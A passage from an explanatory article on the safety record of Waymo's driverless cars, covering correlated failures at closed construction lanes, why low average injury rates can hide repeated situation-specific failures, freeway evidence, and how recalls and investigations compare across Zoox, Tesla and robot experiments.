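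Correlation also affects how the harm is distributed. If each of seven cars independently had a 10% chance of entering a closed lane, the chance that all seven would enter would be one in ten million, compared with 10% if they all behaved alike. The average number of entries is the same in both cases, but when the cars behave alike, construction workers face either none of them or all seven. CBS News also mentions a San Francisco power cut in which Waymo's cars shut down, another case of one event affecting many cars at once.

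A connected fleet has an advantage over separate drivers because, after the first car enters a closure, the company can mark the closure on the maps of all the others. Waymo's June remedy included better ways to identify planned closures and more help from remote assistants. Such measures can prevent repeated entries on the same night without improvements to the driving software, but only if someone notices the first entry quickly.

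### Lower injury rates and repeated failures

The Straits Times reported that Waymo responded to the November recalls by saying its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries. A spokesperson quoted by Wilkins attributed the improvement to fewer crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error".

This claim can be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because the average failure rate can be low while the rate in one situation is high. The injury rate also counts only people who were hurt, while the DMV was concerned about what could happen to workers in the lanes. None of the 11 autumn incidents hurt anyone, so they would not change Waymo's injury rate even if the cars had entered every closed lane they met.

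The average might not stay low if these incidents did cause injuries. If the average trip is five miles long, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in those 40 days. Human drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries over that distance, at the 2013 American rate of 77 per 100 million miles given in the RAND report. If each of the 11 incidents had injured one person, closed lanes alone would have given Waymo's cars about the same injury rate as human drivers. The low average therefore depends partly on these incidents having so far ended without a collision.

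The overall record also provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo's cars carried passengers there for only about a year, with a five-week break in May and June, and the risks differ from those on city streets. Cars move much faster on freeways, but there are normally no pedestrians or crossings. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, including at closures, then the ban moves some passengers into more dangerous cars. Testing this would require a comparison limited to freeway miles, with enough of them to include many closures.

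Most closures are also work sites, so the risk falls on a small group of people. Fewer crashes across a city do little to protect a road crew if the cars remain dangerous in the lanes the crew has closed.

### Other operators and other robots

Waymo's public record is longer partly because its fleet is larger. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla also say that their technology is safer than human drivers, the Los Angeles Times reports. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. An investigation isn't a finding that a vehicle is defective, and one day of service provides too few miles for a useful crash rate. Ranking the companies by number of recalls or investigations would be wrong, because a company with ten times as many trips has ten times as many chances to encounter a closed lane.

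Waymo files its reports under federal rules that apply to motor vehicles and their equipment, so companies file no such reports for a robot arm in a warehouse. Failure counts for robot arms and drones usually come from experiments, such as the 20 flights by Majumdar and colleagues' drone. In these experiments, the researchers know exactly how many times the robot met each condition, a number missing from Waymo's record. But they chose the conditions themselves, so their counts can't show how often a robot in daily use would meet them.
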